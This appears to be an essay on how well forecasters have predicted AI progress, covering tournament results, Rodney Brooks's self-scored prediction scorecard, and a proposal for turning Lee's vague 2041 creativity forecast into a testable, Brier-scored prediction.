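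Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent progress on AI benchmarks. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average chance of 24.6% to what actually happened on three language-model benchmarks and at the Olympiad, and superforecasters gave 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Neither group was sceptical of all progress, since both were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

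The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a later survey, which closed in December 2025. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. As a reader pointed out, the set had only fifteen problems, so this result is less dramatic than it sounds. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

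Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over eighteen months, including in his own forecasts. In 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had solved 94% by September. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem or something similar by the end of 2027. The median date for this in a December 2024 survey of AI researchers was about 2054.

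There is evidence on the other side:

- *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites an analysis from 2021 of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress to be too *fast*.
- Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress. On measures with numbers, AI had moved at about 65% of the pace they predicted, which they later revised to about 75%.
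- Todd found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or the economy so far.

Experts have not consistently done better or worse than other forecasters. They beat the superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest for 2023 in which they underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress since 2021, but mostly on test scores over a few years, so correcting every forecast about creativity by the same factor would be a mistake. In the 2022 tournament, extending existing trends did better than the typical individual forecaster, but there is no comparable trend line for novels.

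### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight. He promised to score them every year until 2050, which is a good way to avoid selective memory. Many are worded "no earlier than" a given year, which makes them fixed-term forecasts. Others are worded "by" a given year or "not in my lifetime".

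In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. He had expected a new "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027. Large language models fit that prediction, but he admitted that he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the date.

Rodney Brooks marks his predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He recently added "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what companies had promised, often because people are helping behind the scenes. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests to human staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The category is useful for recording hidden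 help, but it also lets Brooks claim he was right when many people would say he was wrong.

Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, judged seven of his predictions before their dates arrived. One was that driverless taxis would not serve fifty big American cities before 2028. Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he saw no way for it to reach fifty in 2027. He also loosened the criterion to allow remote operators, which made it easier for Waymo to prove him wrong. He is very probably right, but his verdict is still a forecast because he gave it before 2028.

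Brooks gives no probabilities, so his predictions have no Brier scores. The "no earlier than" form also favours distant dates, since someone who said "no earlier than 2100" about everything would hardly ever be proved wrong. His "by" dates partly guard against this, because they fail if he is too optimistic. Self-scoring is another risk. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check Ray Kurzweil's predictions and found the predictions surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Brooks at least publishes his original wording and his reasons, so others can dispute his scores.

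His newer predictions are vaguer. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". "Pathetic" is vague in the same way as Lee's "struggle to master".

### Rewriting Lee's forecast

Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the most reasonable testable version of a vague prediction, without making it stronger or weaker to suit oneself. Lee said that AI would likely still struggle to master creativity in 2041, because it can't choose its own goals or think across domains. A version that someone could score might be:

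> There is a 75% chance that AI will fail the following test in 2041. An AI system reads the published research in ten fields and proposes five projects in each, choosing the problems itself. No person selects or edits its proposals. Five established researchers in each field also propose one project each. Other researchers, assigned at random, carry out all 100 projects on equal budgets. Specialists who do not know who proposed what then rate the results. AI passes if its average rating is at least as high as the humans'. If nobody runs the test, the forecast is void.

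The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.06 if AI fails the test and 0.56 if it passes. The test covers Lee's point about goals, and since researchers carry out the projects, an idea can't win merely by sounding original. The forecast can only succeed or fail in 2041, so a tally would not record a failure earlier than a success, but nobody learns anything from the forecast until then.

Lee might reject this version because it covers research but not novels or business, and because it compares AI with established researchers, though he never said whom AI had to match. At 100 hours per project, the 100 projects would also take one person about five years. An AI exactly as good as the researchers would still fail about half the time by chance, so the organisers might want more projects.
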